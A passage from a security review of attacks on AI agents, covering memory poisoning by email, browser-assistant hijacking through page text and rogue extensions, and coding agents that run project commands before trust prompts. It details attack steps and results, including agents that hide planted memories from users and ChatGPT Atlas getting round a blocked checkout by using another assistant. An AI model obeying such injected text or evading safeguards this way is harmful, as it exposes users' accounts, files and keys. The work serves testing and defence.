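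Other products have the same exposure. CoSnitch planted instructions in Copilot's memory, and browser assistants add a further route, through the victim's logged-in session.

### Memory poisoning in 2026

Researchers have since measured how often such attacks work from start to finish. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, released in July, trained a model to write a single email that plants a false memory in a personal agent. They delivered each email through a real mail server, among harmless messages. In a separate session, they asked an ordinary question on which the false memory had a bearing. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it. The agent read its mail either on a schedule or because the user had asked. These are the results for 56 test cases:

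| Agent and model | Reads mail | Saved | Hidden from user | Affected later answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | On a schedule | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | On request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | On a schedule | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | On request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

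Zhang and colleagues kept only cases in which the false memory, inserted by hand, had changed the answers of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, so the figures for its effect on later answers are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary false memories. Five handwritten attacks of the kind scanners often use, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, never fully succeeded against either model. A scan based on those attacks would have reported no vulnerability in either one.

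A filter that inspected incoming emails missed about 92% of the attacks. Asking the agent to list what it had done worked much better, cutting the rate of fully successful attacks on OpenClaw from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the list and delete the entry.

The July paper by Gadgil and colleagues is more reassuring about planting hostile text. They found that outside content rarely made Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own trusted files, which fits the failure of the handwritten attacks above, though they mention only exploratory attempts. Most of their experiments began with the hostile text already in place and ran ten trials per condition. One planted rule told the agent to put code that reads the user's private login key into every new program file. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 60% of first sessions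 and 100% of later ones, apparently because it treated the earlier code as normal practice. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time but left the rule in the file, where a weaker model might find it.

Checking a memory when the agent saves it may not be enough. Gao's *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks admit records that look harmless but become harmful later, when combined with other records or when a trigger appears. In Das, Piet and colleagues' *Trojan Hippo* (2026), a planted memory lies dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as finance. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore combines a policy on what to save with a screen on what the agent retrieves, and reports a sharp drop in attacks. *ZoneClaw* (October 2026) lets an agent keep a doubtful claim but gives the claim no authority over the agent's actions. In one of its trials without that defence, the agent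 completed its task and emailed the right person, but also sent a blind copy to the attacker. The evidence of the attack was in the mail server's record.

### The odds for a random probe

Suppose a scanner picks each message at random from ten kinds of action, such as sharing a file, accepting an offer or asking about email. A flaw shows only if *n* particular actions occur in a particular order. If the choices are independent and a session has exactly *n* messages, the chance of hitting the sequence is (1/10)ⁿ. The number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit grows accordingly:

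| Steps in the sequence | Chance per session | Sessions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

A probe is much more likely to complete a multi-step attack in a longer session. With ten messages, the chance of completing three steps in order is about 7%, if unrelated messages in between don't interfere. But if one of the steps is to open a new conversation, a single-session probe cannot succeed, however long the session is.

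The example assumes that the model always obeys once the sequence is complete and that the detector notices, which favours the scanner. It also assumes that steps are chosen blindly, which understates adaptive attacks such as GOAT, and that steps are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Multiplying the three separate rates for Sonnet 4.6 reading mail on a schedule gives 38%, but the measured rate for all three together was 71.4%. When the agent accepted the email's instructions, it usually also kept quiet and later used the memory.

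A tester who knows the sequence shares the file, opens a new chat and sends the message on purpose. Each one-in-ten chance becomes almost certain, and the only remaining uncertainty is how often the agent obeys. The people who found these attacks knew the sequence because they had designed it. An attacker knows it for the same reason, and needs the victim to take only ordinary steps.

### What multi-turn scanners can now reach

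Some scanners now test memory directly. Promptfoo's *Memory Poisoning Plugin* sends a message that establishes a fact, another that tries to corrupt it, and a question that depends on it. Its sample configuration gives each test its own session identifier. Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* describes continuing a conversation either by resending the whole history with every request or by passing along the identifier that the product returns. PyRIT, by contrast, simulates any agent memory in its tests, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes.

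Delayed tool invocation is the easiest of these flaws for an endpoint scanner to reach, because the whole attack fits into one conversation. The scanner would have to upload the document, since pasted text might count as the user's own. It would also have to send a plain "yes", which an attacking model given a harmful goal may never do. Tenable's conversation attack also needs only a follow-up message, but someone must first publish the hostile page.

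SpAIware, Tenable's memory attack and ZombieAgent persist beyond one chat, so a test has to open a second chat in the same account. Adding that step to a scanner is a small change, but the tester would still have to supply the hostile file or page, the server log and, for ZombieAgent, a connected mailbox.

Elapsed time matters when testing agents that work on a schedule. The OpenClaw attack can run when the agent checks its mail, with no chat message to trigger it and perhaps no reply to grade. A second user matters when several people share a knowledge store. Pillar Security's *Untested Memory Persistence Attacks* gives the example of an attacker who plants an instruction in such a store, where every later session inherits it, while the testers had looked only at single sessions. A tester with one account could plant that instruction but would need another person's account to confirm that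 it had spread.

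## Browser assistants acting in a logged-in session

Most of the attacks so far reached only data that a vendor had opened to its assistant or that a user had connected to it. A browser assistant needs no such connection. It is built into a web browser or added as an extension, and it opens pages, reads them, clicks and types for the user. If the user is signed in to Gmail, the assistant can use that account without signing in separately.

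### What the assistant inherits

When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. The site treats a request with the cookie as coming from that person. Browsers also enforce the same-origin rule, which stops a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port) from reading pages from another. Gmail and Reddit have different origins, so a script on a Reddit page cannot read an open Gmail tab.

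The same-origin rule restricts scripts but not the user, who can read an email in one tab and type its contents into another. A browser assistant works from the user's position. The browser sends the user's cookies when the assistant opens a page, and the model's input can hold text from several sites at once. Hostile text on one site can therefore reach private data on another even if every script obeys the rule. Zenity Labs, a security research team, observed that web security has mostly assumed a person behind the clicks, according to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*.

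### A Reddit comment that led to Gmail

Comet is a browser with a built-in assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company. Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant, tested it in July 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe an attack that began with a Reddit comment containing instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it.

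The victim opened the Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet gave part of the page to its model without separating it from the victim's request, and the model followed the instructions in the attacker's comment. Comet opened the victim's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then had Perplexity send a one-time login code to that address, opened Gmail, where the victim was signed in, and read the code. Finally, it posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. With both, the attacker could take over the victim's Perplexity account.

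The victim was already signed in to Perplexity, so the attacker had to make the site ask for a login again. The instructions used a variant of Perplexity's address that the browser treats as a different site. Browsers keep logins separate between sites to protect users, so the existing login did not apply and a new login page appeared.

Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report within two days and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that the flaw was still not fully fixed and reported it again. It recommended separating the user's instructions from page content, checking each proposed action against the user's request, asking the user before sensitive actions, and keeping agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. According to Kaul Sahib's *Prompt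 injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

Attacks through page content continued. In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. That August, Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser assistants at the Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes them:

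- Claude in Chrome read a hostile email while summarising an inbox, then shared the victim's entire Google Drive with the attacker. This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.
- Comet read a calendar invitation, reached the files on the victim's computer and used an unlocked password manager to hand over every stored password.
- Atlas followed a link under a social media post, and the page behind it took over the task and sent phishing messages from the victim's own WhatsApp account. In a second attack, Atlas filled the victim's Amazon cart and put in the attacker's address. When OpenAI's safeguards blocked the checkout, Atlas asked Amazon's own assistant to place the order.

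Some vendors issued patches, and others called the behaviour intended. Perplexity blocked access to local files, and Zenity got around the block twice.

### A link to Comet and a forged request to ChatGPT

CometJacking, LayerX's 2025 attack on Comet, started from a link with a prompt in its address, much like the one-click links to Copilot. Opening the link started a conversation with Perplexity's assistant under the victim's login. LayerX found that an unrecognised value in one part of the address made the assistant consult connected services such as Gmail and Calendar, and its memory of the user, instead of searching the web. The prompt told the assistant to collect emails or meetings and send them to an outside server. Perplexity had checks against sending out sensitive data, but they missed data that the assistant had first converted to Base64, a common way of writing data as text.

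This attack used access that the user had granted to Perplexity, so a tester could try the prompt by hand from a test account with the same services connected. An endpoint scan of that account might have found the gap in the checks on outgoing data, because the request works as ordinary chat text. As with SearchLeak, the scan would not have shown that a stranger's link could submit the request.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That reply is hard to reconcile with LayerX's demonstrations, in which one click sent a user's emails and calendar invitations to LayerX's server. As in the Slack dispute, the harm is that an attacker can write the request and receive the answer.

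LayerX's October 2025 report on Atlas describes a cross-site request forgery attack. A victim who is signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page, which makes the browser send ChatGPT a request with the victim's login attached. The request writes instructions into ChatGPT's memory, which later chats load. The same-origin rule does little to prevent this because it mainly stops a page from reading another site's reply, which this attacker doesn't need. In LayerX's demonstration, an Atlas user later asked ChatGPT for a program and received one that fetched more code from the attacker's server.

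LayerX presented this memory flaw as the first vulnerability in Atlas, although it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX argued that Atlas users were at greater risk because Atlas keeps them signed in by default and is poor at blocking malicious pages. In its test, Atlas let through 97 of 103 such pages (94%), while Chrome let through 53% and Edge 47%. LayerX's claim that Atlas users are up to 90% more exposed seems to compare that 94% with roughly 50% for the other two. The test measured phishing protection, so it is not evidence about the memory flaw.

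LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI but did not publish the technical details, so outsiders cannot check which request the page forged. OpenAI later scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026.

### Extensions that give Claude orders

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is an extension that runs the Claude assistant in a panel beside the page. The website claude.ai can send the extension messages. In April 2026 LayerX found that the extension checked that a message came from a claude.ai page, but not whether it was sent by Anthropic's own code or by a script that another extension had inserted into the page.

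LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and built a test extension that declared no special permissions. According to LayerX, the extension made Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository, and email a summary of the user's last five emails to a stranger, then delete the sent message. When Claude asked for confirmation, the extension repeated its approval until Claude went ahead. For one blocked action, it reworded a file-sharing button on the page to look like a button for requesting feedback.

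Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one and that an upcoming release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The 6 May release kept that part and added approval steps. LayerX could still get around them, for example by opening a Claude panel that acted without asking for approval.

Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Manifold Security showed that any extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still start these tasks by faking a click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension did not check this. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 if the user had chosen "Act without asking", which let the task run silently.

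Manifold reported this on 21 May, along with a setting in the panel's internal address that switched off permission checks. Anthropic closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the faked click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It considered the second report informative only, because only the extension itself set the address. Manifold agreed that an attacker had no direct way to use that setting, but warned that another flaw could provide one. The Hacker News (2026) reported on 14 July that the relevant code had not changed over eight releases, and that Anthropic had marked its internal report on the fix as resolved before 9 June. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Manifold criticised Anthropic for changing what a caller could ask for without checking who was calling. Anthropic took the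 extension out of beta on 27 August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

A malicious extension with permission to read every site already compromises the user, because it can open Gmail itself. But an extension that can only access claude.ai can reach Gmail, Drive and GitHub by having Claude follow its instructions there. Chrome's permissions exist to prevent an extension from gaining this extra access.

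### One extension, five products

In September 2026 the company Forever Security extended the idea to five products based on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome and Edge. The attack is called BragJack (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). In each product, a component inside the browser can see the screen or act on pages, and it accepts commands from a trusted web page belonging to the vendor. A browser extension from Forever Security inserted its own code into that page. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages, as ad blockers do, and one to alter the browser's network traffic.

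The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) lists what the extension could do in each product:

| Product | Control the AI agent | Read local files | Other access | CVE number and score | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Browsing history, screenshots | None | $7,000 |
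| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | CVE-2026-55945, 4.2 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | None | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | None | $600 |

Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January, before the researcher, Gal Weizman, applied the method to the other four. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge on 2 July. The findings without CVE numbers rest on Forever Security's own account, though the bounties suggest the vendors accepted them as security problems of some kind. Nobody has reported real attacks.

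In November Weizman extended the method beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension in control of claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman notes that other Claude features also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

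### What the finders had to set up

All of these tests needed a real browser profile signed in to real services. Brave's test needed a Perplexity account, a Gmail account and a Reddit thread. The extension attacks needed an extension, or a script simulating one, in the same profile as the assistant. A successful test sends actual emails and shares actual files, so the accounts have to be disposable.

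The researchers confirmed the effects in different ways. Brave's test ended in a public comment. LayerX's extension could not read Claude's panel, which Chrome isolates from web pages, so LayerX's researchers triggered each action repeatedly and looked for results such as a sent email or a newly shared file. Manifold used the browser's log, which showed that Claude had accepted a click marked as artificial.

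Manifold also compared the code of two releases byte by byte, and The Hacker News read all 90 script files in the newer one. Neither needed Anthropic's help, because Chrome downloads an extension's code to each user's computer, where anyone can unpack it. Outsiders cannot do this with most of the code of an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers.

### Why the model's API is a different target

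An endpoint scan of a browser assistant's model doesn't include the logged-in session, because a request to the model's API comes with no Gmail cookie or open tab. If a probe tells the model to read the latest email, the model may reply that it has no access to email, and the scanner records a pass. If the model invents an email instead, a crude detector may record a leak that never happened.

Some of these flaws cannot exist at an API. The forged request to ChatGPT worked because browsers attach cookies automatically, whereas a program that calls an API has to supply its key explicitly. The Hacker News wrote of the faked click, "The bug is in the extension, not the model," and the click worked with Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models.

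Even when an attack's success depends on the model's judgement, a result from one setting may not carry over to another. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

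### Tests on simulated sites

So vendors also test browser assistants on simulated sites. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic's first published test, in August 2025, had 123 cases, and that attacks succeeded in 23.6% of them without safeguards. That November, Anthropic used an attacker that tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts per environment.

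Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a newer version with 110 environments. In each one, the model works through Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser, and always encounters an attack in a screenshot or in the text of a page. A program in the environment then checks whether the injection succeeded. Each attack gets ten attempts. The test compares the model alone with "auto mode", which scans incoming content for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions:

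| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

In 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, an older model answered the request. The product passes a request to an older model when the request triggers a filter for hacking or biology content, which happened in about 16% of attempts. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an older model answered and under 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 did. A scan of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this fallback, which is the weaker part of the product.

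Unlike an endpoint scan, the test puts the attack in a page, gives the model a browser to act with, and grades what happened in the environment rather than the wording of the reply. It also includes the safeguards that users get, so it can show that a product is safer than its model.

If the environments were a random sample of possible attacks, a result of 0 out of 110 would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because professional red teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The choice of environments also affects the measured rate. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 3.7% success rate for Opus 5 without safeguards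 across 129 scenarios, compared with 2.09% in the September test.

In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. An automated attack tool succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. A version of the tool with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Both versions had trained on those scenarios, an advantage real attackers rarely have, but the browser test has no comparable stress test.

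Zenity's successful attack on Claude in Chrome a few weeks earlier is consistent with the zeros in the table, because Zenity used the mode that asks before acting and Anthropic reported results for auto mode. The extension attacks differ from the ones Anthropic tested, which arrive in content that the model reads. In an extension attack, a faked click starts one of Claude's built-in tasks, so there is no hostile text for a filter to find.

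## Coding agents that trust files in a project folder

Browser assistants act with a user's logins, while coding agents act with all the permissions of the user's account on the computer. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor read a software project, edit its files and run commands on the developer's machine, which often holds other projects, cloud credentials and the keys to company servers. The language model usually runs on a vendor's servers, and the program on the developer's machine sends it text and carries out the actions in its replies.

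Developers share a project as a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records, and each developer works on a copy, called a clone. Besides code, the folder contains settings that keep the team's tools consistent, and some of these settings start programs. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* lists what coding agents load from a project: MCP servers to launch, hooks (commands that run at fixed moments, such as the start of a session), environment variables, lists of tools that need no approval, and instructions for the model. Anyone who can change those files can choose a command that runs on the machine of a colleague or of a stranger who clones the project. The agent itself can be genuine, unlike in attacks that use malicious releases of the tools.

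Most agents guard against this with a trust prompt. When a developer first opens a folder, the agent asks whether they trust it and is supposed to wait for a yes before loading the project's settings. An endpoint scan sends prompts to the model without opening a folder, so it can't test the settings or the trust prompt.

### Cursor opened folders without asking

Cursor supports the same kind of tasks as Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). A task is a stored command, such as one that builds the project, and a line in the file `.vscode/tasks.json` can make it run as soon as someone opens the folder. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature blocks such tasks until the user grants trust. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (10 September 2025) reported that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust switched off, so opening a hostile folder was enough to run the attacker's command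 under the developer's account without a prompt.

Cursor left the fix to users, replying that they could turn on Workspace Trust themselves, and promised updated security guidance. Oasis Security also advises opening unknown projects in a disposable virtual machine.

A tester needs only Cursor with its default settings and a folder containing a harmless task to confirm this flaw. The task runs before the developer has typed anything, so the model isn't involved.

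### Approval of a name, not a command

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point describe MCPoison, an attack that changes a Cursor setting after the user has approved it. The setting is in `.cursor/rules/mcp.json`, which lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. An attacker who can write to a shared repository adds a server with a harmless command, and the victim approves it once. The attacker then replaces the command but keeps the server's name. The new command runs without a prompt the next time the victim synchronises the project or reopens Cursor, and again at every later opening.

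Check Point's researchers found the flaw by editing the file after approval and checking whether Cursor asked for approval again. It didn't, because it had tied the approval to the server's name. Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests showed that any change to the file, even an added space, now made Cursor ask for approval again. The Hacker News reports a severity score of 7.2 for the flaw.

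In February 2026 Mindgard reported much the same weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Once a user had approved a folder, these agents applied later changes to the project's settings without another approval prompt. All three vendors declined to treat this as a vulnerability.

### An edit that ran before the user could reject it

CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) depended on the model but did not require a hostile project. Aim Labs, the team behind EchoLeak, found it. Abu (2025) explains in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that the team chose Cursor as its next target because MCP servers let the editor read Slack, GitHub and other places where outsiders can write.

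In Aim Labs' demonstration, a developer has connected Cursor to Slack, and an attacker posts a message in a public channel. Cursor fetches the message, and the text leads the model to suggest an addition to `mcp.json` in the user's home folder, the file that lists the user's own MCP servers. Cursor asks the user to accept or reject the suggestion, but it has already written the edit to disk, and it starts any new server in that file immediately. The test command only created an empty file, which appeared before the user could answer.

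Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day for release in version 1.3. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) gives 1.3.9 as the fixed version and describes a related gap inside projects. Cursor asked before editing an existing settings file whose name began with a dot, but not before creating one, so projects without an `mcp.json` were exposed.

An endpoint scan could have tested part of this by putting a Slack message containing instructions into a prompt and checking whether the model proposed the edit. But the mistake was in when Cursor wrote the file, so the scan would probably have given the same result before and after the patch.

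In December 2025, security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a set of flaws he had collected over six months that combine prompt injection with ordinary features of AI code editors. The flaws let an attacker steal data or run code. The Hacker News (2025) counted more than 30, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Zed. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor tested. This suggests that much of the weakness is in features the editors share, although a model that ignored the injected text would have stopped these particular chains.

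### A prompt that named the wrong file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes an attack in which the agent often asked the user for approval, but the prompt concealed what the agent was about to change. The attacker's repository contains a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file elsewhere on the disk. The link looks like a project settings file but leads to the list of keys that allow login to the developer's computer. The project's instructions ask for a line to be added to the "settings", and an agent that follows them adds the attacker's key to the list.

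Wiz, a cloud security company, began by trying a symbolic link in one tool, just to see what would happen. When the agent followed it out of the project folder, Wiz tested others, and six assistants turned out to have some form of the flaw:

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged |
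| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request under the link's name | Fixed |
| Claude Code | A permission request under the link's name | Rejected |

In the Claude Code test, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the target as a settings file for the command shell, but the permission request showed only the harmless name. A scanner that graded the reasoning could have counted this as good behaviour.

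Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. In July it told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict unless the warning missed the case Wiz tested. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 warn the user.

### Claude Code acted before the user had answered

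Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, report three flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code, all from settings that a project can carry:

| Flaw | File | Trigger | Result | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | `.claude/settings.json` | The user accepts the trust prompt | A command runs with no further question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| MCP approval bypass, CVE-2025-59536 | `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code starts | A command runs while the trust prompt is still open | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
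| Redirected traffic, CVE-2026-21852 | `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code starts | The user's API key goes to the attacker before the user answers | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

The researchers read in Anthropic's documentation that a project could define hooks. They wrote a hook that opened the Calculator, then started Claude Code. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so they expected Claude Code to ask again before running the hook. When they accepted the prompt, the Calculator opened immediately, with no further question.

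Anthropic responded with a more explicit warning, so Check Point looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent. It again found one in the documentation, which described two settings that approve a project's MCP servers automatically. Both could be set in the project's own settings file, so a repository could approve its own servers. This time the Calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26. February 2026* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7.

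A project could set the address where Claude Code sent its model requests, so the researchers routed those requests through their own proxy, mitmproxy. Claude Code sent several requests before they had answered the trust prompt, each containing their full API key in plain text. An attacker could capture a user's key the same way by putting their own server's address in a repository.

The key could also expose a team's files, because Anthropic lets several keys share a workspace. Anthropic's API doesn't return uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude make a copy with its code tool and then downloaded the copy.

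An endpoint scan would not have found this flaw, which let a project file replace Anthropic's genuine address with another. The scan would have sent its prompts to the genuine address.

Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, logged the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust prompt. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* focuses on one of them, `git status`, a harmless-looking command that lists changed files. A project's Git settings can name a program to help find those changes, and Git runs it. Sonar knew to look for this flaw because older versions of VS Code and the JetBrains editors had it too.

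Even a correctly timed trust prompt depends on a reliable record of which folders the user has trusted. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 that let a crafted repository point to a folder the user had already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the prompt and ran the project's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the trusted folder's path. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

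### The same startup flaws in the second half of 2026

On 20 July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent can work in a separate copy of the project to avoid touching the files the developer is editing. According to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026), Cursor prepared this copy by running shell commands from a project file before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Cursor's 23 July build moved the commands to after the prompt, but they still ran outside the sandbox when Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

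Manifold's *GitSpawn* findings followed in September. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws in seven command-line agents, based on the Git setting that had worried Sonar. The agents run Git in the background to learn which files have changed, and Git then runs whatever program the project's `.git/config` file names. That program ran before the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and before the user had logged in to Qwen Code.

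An ordinary clone doesn't copy `.git/config`, so the attacker has to deliver the project another way, such as in an archive, through a shared drive or on a USB stick. That makes GitSpawn harder to use against strangers than the flaws in `.claude/settings.json` or `.mcp.json`.

Goose, Cursor and Claude Code had fixes by the time of publication. When Manifold retested on 1 September, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second route in Claude Code still ran the attacker's command. That day, OpenAI published three CVE records for the same flaw in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups, so the flaw was evidently not hard to find by watching which commands an agent ran.

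Anthropic stopped running `git status` before the trust prompt in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026.

### Why the model could pass every probe

CurXecute and GhostApproval require the model to propose or make the edit, but in most of the other cases the model does nothing. According to the advisory for the goose flaw, "the command executes before goose ever contacts the model", so using a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have changed the result.

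Datadog Security Labs found two more such routes. Codex had begun to require approval for hooks, so Datadog looked for other settings with the same effect. In Codex, a project's MCP settings started the attacker's program once the user trusted the project. In Claude Code, a project could change the list of folders the computer searches for programs, so the agent's automatic Git checks ran a program from the repository instead of Git. Neither route required the model to reply or the user to approve a command.

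Automated testing is well suited to finding these flaws, but it has to run the agent itself. A tester could fill a folder with settings that each point to a harmless program, start every new release of the agent in that folder, and use a process monitor to see whether any of the programs run. Adversa AI, a security company, published test files that make four different agents open the Calculator. The tester has to install the agent on a disposable machine but never has to send a prompt.

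### Who is responsible for an untrusted project

Several vendors regard opening hostile code as the user's risk. Anthropic considers it a vulnerability if a project's command runs before the user accepts the trust prompt, but treats acceptance as consent to commands that run afterwards. Cursor closed Manifold's July report as informative, meaning no security impact, partly because the victim had to clone or open an attacker's repository. When Mindgard proposed asking users again after each change to a project's settings, OpenAI objected that users who see too many prompts stop reading them.

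This argument has some merit. A developer who trusts a project usually goes on to build and run its code, and malicious code could do harm at that point without an agent. Anthropic's line is also clear enough to test.

Manifold replied to Cursor that cloning repositories is what the product is for, and that an earlier Cursor flaw with the same precondition, CVE-2025-64109, received a severity score of 8.8. Mindgard replied to OpenAI that project settings rarely change, so an extra prompt would be rare too. It proposed that when a user approves a project, Codex store the settings fingerprint it already computes, and ask again if the fingerprint changes. Mindgard also doubted that code review would catch the problem, since a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a settings file among forty others. These arguments seem stronger than the vendors' for changes made after approval, because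 a person who trusts a project has not judged the contributors who join later.

Consent also depends on what the prompt tells the user. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, compared four agents that all start a project's MCP servers once the user accepts. All four also preselect the answer "yes", so one press of the Enter key is enough:

| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server |
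|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code's earlier prompt warned that a project's MCP file could run code. The prompt also let the user trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. Anthropic had apparently added the earlier warning to fix a hooks flaw that Check Point reported. Anthropic declined Adversa's report because the commands ran after the user accepted the prompt. The hooks flaw also took effect only after acceptance, yet Anthropic published a security advisory for it.

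Anthropic's argument from consent is hardest to apply to automated runs, where nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Many teams run Claude Code automatically on GitHub's servers to review proposed code changes, often through Anthropic's official GitHub action. These runs show no trust prompt, and the official action automatically enables the project's MCP servers. In Adversa's test on its own repository, a proposed change that included an MCP file sent all the server's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. Adversa advises against running Claude Code this way on unreviewed changes.

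## Default settings in enterprise agent platforms

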